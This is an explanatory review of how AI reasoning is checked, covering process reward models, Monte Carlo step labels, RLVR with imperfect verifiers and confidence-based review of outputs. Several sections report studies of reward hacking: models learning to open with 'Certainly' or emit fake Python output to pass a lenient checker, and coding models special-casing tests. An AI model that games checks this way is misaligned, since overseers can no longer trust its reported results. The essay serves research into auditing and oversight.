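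Strict rules can also produce false alarms. Uesato and colleagues print five randomly chosen solutions that raters had marked as flawed. They consider one of them correct and say the rater objected to a blank line. In another, the marked step correctly calculates that 60 cookies at 10 cents each cost $6, apart from some stray decimals. Even the bread solution can be read charitably, if the model got 55 from line 1 without showing the calculation and then worked backwards to the number sold. The two raters agreed on 87% of solutions, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.34. Uesato and colleagues explain that a wrong answer usually comes from a fairly clear mistake, while errors behind right answers can be subtle.

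Harmless slips therefore account for part of the measured rates. How large a part is unknown for ProcessBench, because Zheng and colleagues did not record each error's type or its effect on the answer. Harmless slips probably don't explain why the rates rise with problem difficulty. Wang and colleagues let annotators ignore minor errors, and the rate still rose from MATH to the harder sets.

How much a harmless slip matters depends on what the auditor wants to know. A false side remark is no reason to doubt the answer, but it could mislead a student who reads the solution. Mistakes that happen to cancel are more serious, because the same method would fail on other numbers.

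### Checkers who know the right answer

A right answer may also make a checker less likely to notice a bad step. Yeadon and colleagues had eight language models look for errors in the physics solutions, with and without the correct answer. Having the correct answer raised the share of flawed solutions the models caught by 29.9 percentage points when the solution's answer was wrong. When the solution's answer was right but a step was false, the share changed by −8.3 points (95% interval −19.6 to 3.0), so there is no sign that having the correct answer helped. The researchers had warned the models that a correct answer does not imply sound reasoning.

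Overall scores hide this weakness, as they did for the detectors tested on FaithCoT-Bench. When the correct answer was available, the models' balanced accuracy averaged 0.796, lower than the 0.888 they would have scored on the same data by simply flagging every wrong answer.

In a further experiment, the researchers took 82 solutions with wrong answers and told seven of the models that each solution's answer was known to be correct. The share of solutions the models flagged was 65.9 percentage points lower than when they had the true answer, and 38.9 points lower than when they had no answer. In 177 cases, a model without an answer had located the first error exactly. The same model approved the solution in 98 of those cases when told that the wrong answer was correct, and in two when given the true answer. Benchmark answer keys also contain mistakes. Of the 99 questions that Yeadon and colleagues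 reviewed closely, 16 had a reference answer that was wrong or made no physical sense.

These experiments tested models, but human annotators may be influenced in the same way. Zheng and colleagues gave their experts the reference answers because the experts had become hesitant and slow when unsure how to solve a problem. Yeadon and colleagues acknowledge that, in their own study, access to the answers may have made it easier to miss subtle errors in solutions that reached the right answer. If so, the published rates of such errors are too low.

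## Process reward models labelled and tested by final answers

Right answers can rest on wrong steps, so developers also check the steps. To do this at scale, they use process reward models, which are trained to score each step of a solution. The scores are used to pick the best of several solutions or to guide further training. Because paying people to label steps is expensive, many developers infer the step labels from final answers, and many also test the finished reward model by final answers. The resulting model may mainly detect right answers rather than sound reasoning.

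### Labelling a step by where it leads

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Qwen team at Alibaba labelled solution steps without human readers. The team took about 500,000 problems with known answers and had Qwen models write six to eight solutions to each. They then labelled the steps by Monte Carlo estimation, which estimates a probability from repeated random trials.

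1. A model reads the problem and the solution up to and including the step in question.
2. It completes the solution eight times.
3. A program compares the eight final answers with the known answer.
4. If at least one is right, the step counts as correct. If all eight are wrong, the step counts as an error, and the team discards the steps after it.

A step is labelled correct if any of eight completions from it reaches the right final answer, and nobody reads the step itself. Suppose a step is wrong, but the model recovers from the mistake in 20% of its completions. The chance that all eight fail is 0.8⁸, or about 17%, so the wrong step is labelled correct about 83% of the time. Sampling more completions raises this error rate, which would be about 97% with sixteen.

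A stricter rule causes the opposite mistake. Requiring two right answers out of eight would cut the 83% to 50%. But on a hard problem the model may also reach the right answer only 20% of the time after a valid step, and the rule would then mark half of those steps as errors. The eight final answers don't show whether the model sometimes repairs a bad step or usually fails to build on a good one. Zhang and colleagues tried thresholds from one to seven right answers out of eight, and the reward models got worse as the threshold rose.

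*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared Monte Carlo labels with human ones. The Monte Carlo labels were right for only 61% to 67% of steps, depending on the model, and neither a more capable model nor more completions solved the problem. In one of the paper's examples, a solution has to add the smallest and largest prime factors of 10,101. It correctly finds 10,101 = 3 × 7 × 481, but treats 481 as prime and answers 484. The correct answer is 40, because 481 = 13 × 37. A reward model trained on Monte Carlo labels gave the false step 88.9 out of 100, but gave only 40.3 to a valid step in another solution, which converted a number from base 3.

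Zhang and colleagues attribute the problem to confusing two kinds of model. A value model predicts the chance of eventually reaching the right answer, whereas a process reward model should judge whether the current step is correct. Monte Carlo labels are suitable for training value models.

### Two tests that rank the labels differently

Developers usually test a process reward model with best-of-N sampling. A language model writes N solutions to a problem, the reward model picks the one it rates highest, and a program checks that solution's final answer. The steps affect the result only by influencing which solution the reward model picks.

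The Qwen team ran this test on seven sets of questions, with eight solutions per problem. They also used ProcessBench, the set of expert-checked solutions from the previous section. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies: the share of flawed solutions in which the reward model locates the first error, and the share of error-free solutions that it marks as error-free. All four reward models in the table started from the same 7-billion-parameter model.

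| Source of step labels | Labelled solutions | Best-of-8 | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo (the public Math-Shepherd dataset) | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Monte Carlo (the team's own data) | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| LLM judge (the team's own data) | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| Human labels (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

Training on the team's Monte Carlo labels gives the highest best-of-8 score, and training on the human labels gives the third highest. The human labels lead by 16.4 points on finding wrong steps, with less than a third of the data.

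The one-point lead on best-of-8 is weak evidence, because about two thirds of it comes from a single benchmark, Minerva Math, and the team gives no margin of error. All four models also scored below the 66.2 achieved by taking the most common answer among the eight solutions. The ProcessBench difference is much larger, but the human labels cover different problems and solutions, so the source of the labels isn't the only thing that changed. The LLM judge labelled the same solutions as the team's Monte Carlo method, and in that cleaner comparison the order still reverses between the two tests, though by smaller amounts.

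The damage from Monte Carlo labels depends on how hard the problems are. On grade-school problems, they produced a better F1 than human labels (74.0 against 68.2). On the olympiad problems of Omni-MATH, they produced an F1 of 19.8, against 44.3 for human labels, and the reward model trained on them wrongly flagged errors in nearly half of the sound solutions. This fits the arithmetic above, since a model often fails to finish a hard problem even from a valid step.

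### Why best-of-N favours recognising answers

On a hard problem, two of eight solutions might reach the right answer through mistakes while the other six get the answer wrong. A reward model that identifies the right answer picks one of the two and scores a point. A reward model that correctly finds an error in all eight has no basis for ranking those two higher, so it has only a one in four chance of picking one of them. Best-of-N therefore penalises accurate step-checking when a right answer comes from faulty reasoning.

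Zhang and colleagues tested reward models on the 521 solutions in ProcessBench that have a right answer but contain a wrong step. Pooled figures are more informative than their published averages, which give the seven grade-school cases as much weight as the 259 from Omni-MATH. Seven public reward models from other groups located the wrong step in between 10% and 21% of the 521 cases. The team's own model located it in 33% when trained on human labels and in 4% when trained on Math-Shepherd's Monte Carlo labels.

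A solution's overall score is often the product or minimum of its step scores, so one low score can decide the outcome. Four of the public models gave their lowest score to the final step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. This doesn't prove that the models disregarded earlier steps, since a flawed solution can reasonably look worst at the end. But using the final step's score alone also selected better solutions than the product or minimum did for reward models trained on Monte Carlo labels, while it selected worse ones for those trained on human or LLM-judge labels.

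Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) saw a complete collapse of this kind in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*. They trained a step scorer with no step labels, using only the correctness of the final answer and the rule that a solution is as bad as its worst step. The scorer soon gave meaningful scores only at the last step and a trivial value everywhere else. The last score is based on the whole solution, so it is enough to predict the label, and training doesn't require the earlier scores to be useful.

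Their remedy replaces the worst score with a weighted average in which every step keeps some weight and suspicious steps get more. If pₜ is the predicted chance that the solution contains an error by step t, the prediction for the whole solution is

Σ wₜpₜ, where wₜ = exp(pₜ/α) / Σⱼ exp(pⱼ/α)

A small α brings the result close to the highest pₜ, and a large α close to a plain average. Jia and colleagues report that their method detects errors better than other methods trained only on final answers. But their labels treat every solution with a right answer as free of errors, so a solution that reaches the right answer despite wrong steps trains the scorer to accept those steps.

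### Showing people only convincing failures

The human labels in the Qwen comparison come from PRM800K, an OpenAI dataset of about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. To build it, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, paid people to mark each step of solutions by a model based on GPT-4 as positive, negative or neutral. For labelling, they mostly chose "convincing wrong-answer solutions", which reach a wrong answer but get a high score from the current best reward model. That reward model must be mistaken about at least one step in each, so a human label is sure to correct something.

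The researchers collected most of the data in a second phase of ten rounds, retraining the reward model between rounds to find new wrong solutions that it scored highly. Only 14.2% of all the labelled solutions reach the correct final answer. In the second phase the share was 13.2%, and those solutions were included because the researchers added them by hand or because the automatic grader made a mistake.

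This is the reverse of a correctness filter, so solutions with right answers but wrong steps are largely absent, and PRM800K can't be used to estimate how common they are. In the main phase, labellers stopped at the first wrong step, so later steps have no labels. Labellers also knew the correct final answer, which may have made them less likely to notice errors in solutions that reached it.

The omission did surprisingly little harm to the reward model that the Qwen team trained on PRM800K. On Omni-MATH, it located the error in 29.8% of all flawed solutions and in 28.2% of those with a right answer. The reward model trained on Math-Shepherd, whose labels are inferred from final answers, did worse on both, at 4.0% and 1.2%. Learning to find errors in solutions with wrong answers seems to carry over to solutions with right answers, at least when people label the errors.

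Lightman and colleagues still judged their reward models by best-of-N, and their best one picked a right answer for 78.2% of 500 held-out competition problems. They estimate that choosing convincing wrong answers made labelling 2.6 times as efficient, but that estimate also rests on final answers. A smaller experiment gives more direct evidence against outcome labels. They trained reward models to predict whether a whole solution was correct, using labels from either a final-answer check or their large process reward model. The process reward model's labels worked noticeably better, which they attribute to its ability to mark down solutions that reach the right answer by incorrect reasoning.

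### Training on whatever passes

Many developers don't use step labels. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model attempts a problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The worry is that attempts that reach the right answer by luck get the same reward as those with sound reasoning.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that the method improves reasoning anyway. Let p be the chance that an attempt reasons soundly, α the chance that a sound attempt gets the right answer, and β the chance that a flawed one does. The average reward is pα + (1 − p)β. Common versions of RLVR compare each attempt with this average, and, up to a scaling factor,

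expected advantage of a sound attempt = (1 − p)(α − β)

expected advantage of a flawed attempt = −p(α − β)

If α is greater than β, training favours sound reasoning on average. Wen and colleagues' proof assumes a large group of attempts at each problem, some right and some wrong.

Some flawed attempts are rewarded even when flawed attempts have a negative advantage on average. In the previous section's example of hard problems, 10 of 100 attempts are sound and nine of the other 90 get the right answer by luck, so the average reward is 0.19. All 19 right answers, including the lucky ones, have an advantage of 0.81, and the 81 wrong answers have −0.19. The flawed attempts average −0.09 only because most of them got the wrong answer. If the nine lucky attempts made unrelated mistakes, rewarding them may do little. But if they all used one bad method that reliably produces the expected answer,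 its β is close to 1 and training will reinforce it. Wen and colleagues acknowledge such exceptions.

Their experiments address a puzzle about RLVR. Pass@K is the chance that at least one of K attempts has the right answer. On this measure, a model trained by RLVR usually beats its original version at first, but the original catches up when K is large. Some researchers concluded that training only makes the model find answers faster and adds no new ability. Wen and colleagues suspected that the original model was collecting lucky answers, so they defined CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both its answer and its chain of thought are correct. With G attempts, C right answers and D right answers with correct reasoning,

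Pass@K = 1 − (G − C choose K) / (G choose K)

CoT-Pass@K = 1 − (G − D choose K) / (G choose K)

For example, if a model makes four attempts and gets two right answers, one of them through sound reasoning, its Pass@2 is 83% and its CoT-Pass@2 is 50%.

They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by RLVR. On two years of AIME problems, the original model caught up on Pass@K but stayed well behind on CoT-Pass@K, even with 1,024 attempts. The 2025 problems appeared after the original model's training data ended, so it couldn't have answered them from memory. The trained model's advantage was less clear on two easier sets, and it showed no improvement on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

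These results depend on who decides that a chain of thought is correct. Wen and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to judge each chain several times, and they applied three rules, which required at least one favourable verdict, a majority, or all of them. They also checked some of its verdicts on the hardest problems by hand. These precautions help with random mistakes but would not remove a consistent bias. With 1,024 attempts, one lenient verdict is enough to count a problem as solved, which would help the original model and make the gap look too small. A judge that mistakes brief or untidy solutions for incomplete ones could make the gap look too large. Physics experiments by Yeadon and colleagues showed that even much stronger models have difficulty detecting errors behind right answers.

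When Wen and colleagues repeated the training, accuracy on most of the easier training problems was close to 100% after 180 steps, but the same judge still found flawed reasoning in a substantial share of the right answers. That share fell steadily but slowly. Someone watching only accuracy would have concluded that the model had nothing left to learn from these problems.

### Checkers that accept the same wrong solution every time

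A checker's mistakes may be random or systematic. If a checker accepts a wrong answer at random, it will usually reject the same answer next time, so the model learns little from the mistake. But a weak test suite accepts the same wrong program every time, so the model can learn to produce it.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random and systematic errors by adding them to a perfect checker in controlled ways. They trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Moderate random errors only delayed learning, as did most systematic rejections of right answers. When the checker rejected every answer written in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved as usual.

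Systematically accepting wrong answers did lasting damage. When the checker accepted any answer close to the right one, the models learned to get close and stopped improving. When it accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", they learned to open with that word, and their accuracy levelled off below normal. When the word was "python", they began to write Python-like code followed by an invented output, and their accuracy fell almost to zero.

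The checker's error rate did not predict the outcome of training. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near-misses the checker accepted, leaving only those on one side of the right answer. This checker made fewer mistakes at the start of training, but training with it produced worse models. In their tests with trigger phrases, the result depended mainly on how often the model already used the phrase and whether responses containing it tended to be right or wrong.

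These errors were artificial. Rajan's audit, described earlier, found that real test suites for code accept incorrect patches, but it did not examine what happens to a model trained with such suites. Chuyifei Zhang (2026) tested this in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, preregistering the main comparisons before the training data existed. Zhang trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on the same 250 Python tasks. One copy's reward was computed from the tasks' original tests, about three per task, and the other's from a stronger set of about 105 per task. Zhang repeated the training with five random seeds and then with two other model families.

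The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but did little measurable harm to the model. On 292 new tasks, the model trained on the strong tests scored only 0.20 points higher, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to 0.74. The whole interval is below the preregistered limit of 1.5 points for a tolerable loss.

Some of the rewarded code was certainly bad. Zhang examined all 2,821 solutions in the main experiment that passed the weak tests but failed the strong ones. About 48% were wrong (interval 36% to 61%), and the rest failed for other reasons, such as faults in the strong tests or time limits. In about 12% of the groups where any attempt passed the weak tests, every attempt that passed them failed the strong tests, so all the reward in those groups went to solutions that failed the strong tests.

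But these solutions did not become more common during training, and the untrained models already produced the same wrong outputs. Zhang concludes that the weak tests rewarded mistakes the models already made rather than teaching them to exploit the tests. Egashira and colleagues' results may differ because writing "Certainly" earned a reward on every problem, while a wrong program that passes one Python task is usually useless on the next. Zhang's result covers small models and 400 training steps, and a more capable model might find a trick that works across many tasks.

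Developers can find the weak spots before training. Zhang drew 16 solutions per task from the untrained model and recorded what share of those that passed the weak tests failed the strong ones. This share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of rewarded solutions that failed the strong tests during training.

Without an independent check of correctness, the training record can't show whether the checker accepted wrong responses. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove this in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* by comparing two worlds with the same checker, one in which every accepted response is right and another in which some are wrong. Training would produce the same prompts, responses and rewards in both, so no analysis of that record could tell them apart. The proof doesn't apply to an auditor who can read a response and judge it, because that judgement is new information.

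They then trained a small language model to replace digits according to given rules, using a checker that looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, which they had already taught the model to copy some of the time. After training, the checker accepted 99.4% of responses, but only 2.2% were correct. When they properly checked a random quarter of the accepted responses and used the results to adjust the training, the share of correct responses rose to 95.2%. Checking all the accepted responses raised it only to 97.2%. Auditing only accepted responses makes sense here because the aim is to find the wrong ones among them.

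### Clean outcomes from a bad process

Even a perfect check of the outcome may not be enough. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), Ariana Azarbal and colleagues tried to train models only on honest solutions. They gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems and a prompt that encouraged it to hack the tests, for instance by writing code that special-cases a test instead of solving the problem. They sampled ten responses to each problem, selected ones that did not hack, and removed any remaining hacks with an LLM judge and by hand. They then deleted the encouraging prompt and fine-tuned models on the remaining 146 examples.

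This training made GPT-4o hack more than before. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often, hacked less. But every model hacked more than it did after standard training, in which the encouraging prompt stayed in the examples. The likely cause is the reasoning that accompanied the honest code. Half of the examples mentioned a test case, and 32% included an intention to pass the tests. The models may have learned to think about the tests even though no example ended in a hack.

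The evidence for that explanation is incomplete. Azarbal and colleagues had not tried training on the code without the reasoning, which would show whether the reasoning was responsible. A reader also objected that keeping the prompt in standard training makes the two methods hard to compare, since a model can learn to hack only when asked. But the rise in GPT-4o's hacking doesn't depend on that comparison.

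Filters are rarely this accurate in practice, and even a few bad examples that get through can matter. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that models can learn test-hacking when as little as 1% of their fine-tuning examples contain it. Developers face both problems when they build training sets for agents by keeping the runs that pass.

### Better labels and a second test

The Qwen team used consensus filtering to deal with noisy step labels. They had an LLM judge check the same solutions as the Monte Carlo method and kept a solution only if both placed the first error at the same step, or both found no error. This left about 40% of the 860,000 solutions. A reward model trained on those was much better at finding wrong steps than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels, and about as good as one trained on all the judge's labels.

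They then applied the filter to three million solutions, which left 1.5 million, and released the resulting reward models. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 67.6 on best-of-8 and 73.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 64.9 and 56.5 for the model trained on human labels. Of the 521 solutions that contain a wrong step but reach the right answer, the 7-billion-parameter model located the wrong step in 56%, and a 72-billion-parameter version did so in 66%.

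Consensus filtering probably removes many solutions from the training data that reach the right answer despite a wrong step. The model recovered from the mistake once in such a solution, so one of the eight completions may well recover too. If one does, the Monte Carlo method labels the step correct, the judge labels it wrong, and the filter discards the solution. The released models still handle these cases far better than earlier ones, but keeping the judge's label in these disagreements might help further.

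Xie and colleagues corrected the labels instead. A language model read each completion that reached the right answer and checked whether it had got there by revising the step being assessed. If so, the completion no longer counted in the step's favour. With 128,000 solutions, this raised the ProcessBench F1 from 30.4 to 44.3. They then retrained the reward model several times, replacing labels that strongly conflicted with its predictions, and reached 57.4. The best-of-8 score also rose, from 71.5 to 74.7 and then to 75.9. But taking the most common answer scored 75.8, so even after a 27-point improvement in finding errors, the reward model was barely better than a vote at choosing answers.

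A step-level test takes more work to build than an answer key, because experts must read the solutions, but it reveals differences that best-of-N misses. Zhang and colleagues recommend using both step-level tests and best-of-N. They compared their 72-billion-parameter process reward model with an older Qwen model of the same size that gives each solution a single score. The two were almost level on best-of-8, at 69.3 and 68.9, but on ProcessBench, a step-level test, their model scored 78.3 and the older one 38.9.

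Even the step-level score is more informative with a separate figure for solutions that reach the right answer. On competition problems from MATH, the public reward model Skywork-PRM-7B located the error in 43.8% of all flawed solutions, but in only 26.6% of the flawed solutions that reached the right answer.

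## Judging reasoning by the model's most confident outputs

Deployed systems rarely have an answer key, so many of them use the model's confidence to choose among several attempts or to decide which answers need a human check. Pathak and colleagues base the best defence of filtering on this practice. They argue that if a system acts on a model's most confident outputs, an auditor should grade the reasoning in those outputs, because an average over all outputs gives equal weight to attempts the system would never use. Scoring only correct answers biases an estimate of a model's overall faithfulness, but a score for confident outputs isn't meant to estimate that.

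### The confidence formula and the rubric

The Filtered Reasoning Score is based on the most confident tenth of a model's solutions. The researchers take 16 solutions to each problem and rank the solutions to all the problems in one list by confidence, which they compute from the probabilities that the model gave to its own tokens (words or parts of words). An LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini, then grades the reasoning in 50 solutions chosen at random from the top tenth.

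The confidence in a solution r is

C(r) = (1/|L|) × Σ P(t), summed over the tokens t in L

where L is the tenth of the solution's tokens that the model considered least likely, and P(t) is the probability it gave to token t. If a solution has 100 tokens and the ten least likely have an average probability of 0.4, its confidence is 0.4. The formula leaves out the other 90 because most tokens are predictable in good and bad solutions alike. Some unlikely tokens express doubt, such as "confuse" and "misunderstood". Others are openers such as "Okay" and "Alright", where the model was only choosing between equivalent words.

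The judge gives each solution a grade from 1 to 5 on four criteria:

- faithfulness: the reasoning is consistent and takes no hidden shortcuts
- coherence: each step leads naturally to the next
- utility: every step helps, and the calculations are right
- factuality: the claims are true and fit the problem

"Faithfulness" here mainly describes the text, not how the model reached its answer. To get a score out of 100, the researchers subtract 1 from each grade, divide by 4, average the results and multiply by 100.

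### What tighter filtering did to nine models

Pathak and colleagues tested nine open models on six benchmarks, which cover arithmetic, competition mathematics, graduate-level science and common sense. The scores in this table are averages over the six benchmarks. The column for all solutions comes from a separate sample of 100 questions per benchmark.

| Model | All solutions | Top 50% | Top 10% | Right answers in top 10% |
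|---|---|---|---|---|
| DS-R1-7B | 77.1 | 85.7 | 88.5 | 77.1% |
| DS-R1-1.5B | 63.1 | 72.2 | 79.9 | 70.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 71.9 | 74.0 | 76.3 | 68.0% |
| Phi-4 | 75.0 | 73.4 | 74.2 | 51.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 74.4 | 76.9 | 73.8 | 49.8% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 77.4 | 81.5 | 69.7 | 79.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.2 | 67.5 | 68.1 | 64.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8 | 58.7 | 63.1 | 64.6% |
| Gemma 7B | 41.7 | 40.1 | 26.3 | 15.1% |

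DS-R1-7B, a small DeepSeek model, and Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning have almost the same average score over all solutions. When the filter tightens from the most confident 50% of solutions to the most confident 10%, DS-R1-7B's score rises from 85.7 to 88.5, while Phi-4-Reasoning's falls from 81.5 to 69.7. The two models' most confident answers are about equally accurate, so measuring accuracy alone would not reveal this difference.

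The cause in Phi-4-Reasoning is repetition, which raises the measured confidence because a model assigns high probability to words it is repeating. In one problem, Frank finishes a 249-page book in three days, and the model has to work out how many pages he reads a day. It correctly divided 249 by 3 to get 83, then repeated phrases such as "I'll produce final answer" for about 8,600 characters. Suppose the 100-token solution above has an average probability of 0.95 on its other 90 tokens, and the model adds 900 repeated tokens with probabilities close to 1. The least likely tenth is now the whole original solution, so the measured confidence rises from 0.4 to about 0.9.

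The judge gave the answer about Frank 5 for factuality, 2 for faithfulness and 1 for each of the other two criteria, for a score of 31. In a physics question about three interacting spins, the same model stated the right option without deriving it and then fell into the same loop. The judge graded that answer 2, 2, 2 and 3, which also gives a score of 31. The physics solution is confident and correct but has almost no reasoning behind it, while the reading solution about Frank has sound reasoning followed by junk. An auditor therefore can't tell which of these problems a model has from a low score without reading the solutions.

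A process reward model trained on Math-Shepherd's labels made the opposite mistake. Across all solutions to the mathematics benchmarks, it ranked Phi-4-Reasoning first of the nine models because each line that Phi-4-Reasoning repeated was valid on its own.

The confidence filter accounts for only two of the six places Qwen2.5-7B drops between the ranking by accuracy and the ranking by Filtered Reasoning Score. The model ranks first by accuracy when it produces one solution per problem with no randomness. With the random sampling used for the score, it ranks third by accuracy and fifth by average reasoning quality. Applying the filter moves it to seventh.

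Pathak and colleagues also tested whether choosing by confidence improves the reasoning users would see. For 50 questions per benchmark, they compared the most confident of the 16 solutions with another chosen at random. For five of the nine models, the most confident solution had worse reasoning on average. Phi-4-Reasoning's most confident solutions scored 60.6, compared with 74.0 for the random ones. This strengthens the case for auditing confident outputs, because a system that selects them may be making its reasoning worse. The Filtered Reasoning Score predicted the effect of choosing by confidence better than accuracy did, but it explained only about a quarter of the variation, or 13% when a different model judged the effect.

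### Weak points of the score

The judge, GPT-4o-mini, saw the correct answer when it graded the reasoning. Physics experiments by Yeadon and colleagues suggest that this may have led it to score flawed solutions with right answers too highly. As a check, ten people graded 500 solutions, and the judge came within one point of them on 78% of the grades, which is loose agreement on a five-point scale. The people also saw the correct answers, so the comparison can't reveal a bias they shared with the judge.

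Ranking all the solutions in one list doesn't match how most systems work. A user with a hard question still gets an answer to it, but about 36% of the problems have no solution in the top 10%. Pathak and colleagues reply that the filter doesn't simply pick easy problems. On MATH-500, the hardest level accounts for 26.8% of the problems and 21.2% of the kept solutions, a fairly small shift. Keeping the most confident solution to each problem would fit the deployment argument better, and doing so gave a broadly similar ranking of models (rank correlation 0.75).

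None of the models has more than 14 billion parameters, and none of the tasks involved an agent using tools. The results show that choosing outputs by confidence can favor worse reasoning, but not whether this happens in today's leading models.

The score also doesn't cover the other 90% of outputs. If a system passes these to human reviewers, the reasoning in them matters too, because reviewers may rely on it to find errors. The researchers graded 50 solutions from each tenth of the top half of the ranking. Grading 50 from each tenth of the bottom half as well would show whether reasoning gets better or worse as confidence falls, and would give an overall average, for about twice as much grading.

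### Reviewing only the uncertain outputs

In practice, people often do the reverse of what Pathak and colleagues recommend. They review the outputs with low confidence and accept the rest unread. The theory behind this is selective prediction, in which a system answers some cases and abstains on others. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to work by Chow in 1970 on when a classifier should reject a case. Two quantities describe such a system, as *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) sets out. If g(x) = 1 means that the system answers case x,

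coverage = P(g(x) = 1)

selective risk = E[loss | g(x) = 1]

When each mistake counts as a loss of 1, the selective risk is the error rate among the accepted answers. Raising the confidence threshold usually lowers this risk, but it also lowers coverage.

Suppose a company has 10,000 outputs and sends the least confident 1,000 to reviewers, who find every error in them.

| Group | Outputs | Error rate | Wrong outputs |
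|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted unread | 9,000 | 2% | 180 |
| Reviewed | 1,000 | 30% | 300 |
| All | 10,000 | 4.8% | 480 |

Coverage is 90% and the selective risk is 2%. The review is efficient, since the 1,000 reviewed outputs contain 300 errors, while 1,000 drawn at random would contain 48 on average. But 180 wrong outputs go unreviewed. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) call the share of wrong answers that nobody reviews the wrong-answer exposure ratio. Here it is 180/480, or 37.5%.

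Confidence-based review can work well. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study of fact-checking AI outputs, found that using the AI rater's confidence to combine its ratings with human ones gave better results than either alone. According to *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), such gains depend on people and AI making different errors, and on having a way to exploit the difference.

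*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) examines a rule for choosing between two AI judges. JEV, a cheap commercial model, returns a verdict and its probability instead of text. The rule accepts JEV's verdict if the probability is at least 0.9 and otherwise asks GPT-6 Astra, which is far more expensive. It would accept 3,744 of JEV's 4,850 verdicts on the quality or accuracy of responses. On those, JEV was right 94.7% of the time and GPT-6 94.4%, so asking GPT-6 would not have improved accuracy. On the other 1,106, GPT-6 was right 75.0% of the time and JEV 67.7%.

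The rule would still accept about 36% of JEV's errors, close to the invented figure above. Most of these errors came from a benchmark with many faulty labels, so the true share may be lower.

### The selective-labels problem

The company in the example would not know that 2% of its accepted outputs are wrong. If 6% were wrong, it would accept 540 wrong outputs instead of 180, but the reviewers' records would still show 1,000 outputs and 300 errors.

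*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes the general difficulty. Its main example is a judge deciding whether to release a defendant on bail. The court learns whether a defendant would fail to return only if the judge releases that person. The judge's decisions therefore determine which outcomes are available for evaluating a prediction model, and the released defendants are not a random sample.

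D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, met the same problem when advising a company on small loans. When loan officers approved an applicant whom the AI would refuse, the repayment record showed who was right, but when they refused someone whom the AI would approve, there was no loan to record. Suppose officers refuse 300 of 1,000 applicants, and the AI would approve 100 of those 300. Anywhere from none to all of the 100 might default. The records of approved applicants aren't a safe guide to how these 100 would repay, because the officers may have acted on impressions that nobody wrote down.

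Lakkaraju and colleagues' solution, called contraction, relies on some judges being more lenient than others. Suppose two judges each see 100 similar defendants, and the lenient one releases 90 and the strict one 80. The researchers know what happened to the lenient judge's 90. The model picks the ten riskiest of these to detain, and the researchers compare how many of the remaining 80 failed to return with how many of the strict judge's 80 did. D'Amour describes newer work by Ben-Michael and colleagues, who use randomised trials to calculate upper and lower bounds on how well an AI would do alone.

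An auditor of AI outputs can usually get the missing labels by checking the accepted outputs, which takes only time. By comparison, nobody can find out what a detained defendant would have done if released.

### How often models are confidently wrong

Li and colleagues also counted confident errors on two benchmarks, RewardBench and JudgeBench, in which a judge picks the better of two responses. GPT-6 Astra was at least 0.9 confident in 41% of its errors on RewardBench and 25% on JudgeBench. The shares were 53% and 68% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 21% and 12% for JEV. A reviewer who checked only verdicts with confidence below 0.9 would miss all of these errors.

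The share of a model's errors that were confident is different from the error rate among its confident verdicts, which a company needs in order to know how far to trust an accepted verdict. On JudgeBench, only 12% of JEV's errors were confident, but 6.5% of its confident verdicts were wrong. For GPT-6, 25% of errors were confident, and 2.0% of confident verdicts were wrong.

The error rate can also change with the material. JEV got 1.5% of its confident verdicts wrong when the better response was also the more elaborately written one, and 7.9% wrong when the worse response was more elaborate. In a test of detecting false statements in general prose with no reference text, JEV was right only 53.5% of the time, with an average confidence of 0.91. Its confidence was no better than chance at separating right verdicts from wrong ones.

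Missing information can cause confident errors. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) gives the example of a contract that defines "Trademarks" as only the names on an attached list. Another clause requires a distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. A model that sees only this clause will probably answer with confidence that the duty also covers similar names that aren't on the list, because nothing in the clause suggests otherwise.

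The researchers tested this with 761 questions about invented workplace vocabularies. Without the definitions, DeepSeek V4 Flash got 229 wrong. They then asked each question ten more times, and in 93 of the 229 cases (41%) the model gave the same wrong answer every time. For common words with a new meaning, the AUROC for detecting errors was 0.56 using agreement between the ten answers and 0.46 using the model's stated confidence, both close to chance. Supplying the definitions raised accuracy from 70% to 97%.

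Wu and Xiao found that JEV's confidence became much more useful once JEV had a short definition. On questions about real contracts, its AUROC rose from 0.64 to 0.87. The definitions also changed which questions JEV got wrong, so better calibration may not fully explain the increase. Okutomi (2026) suggests in *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models* that some confident errors are stable. In three open models, small disturbances did not clearly affect confident errors more than confident correct answers.

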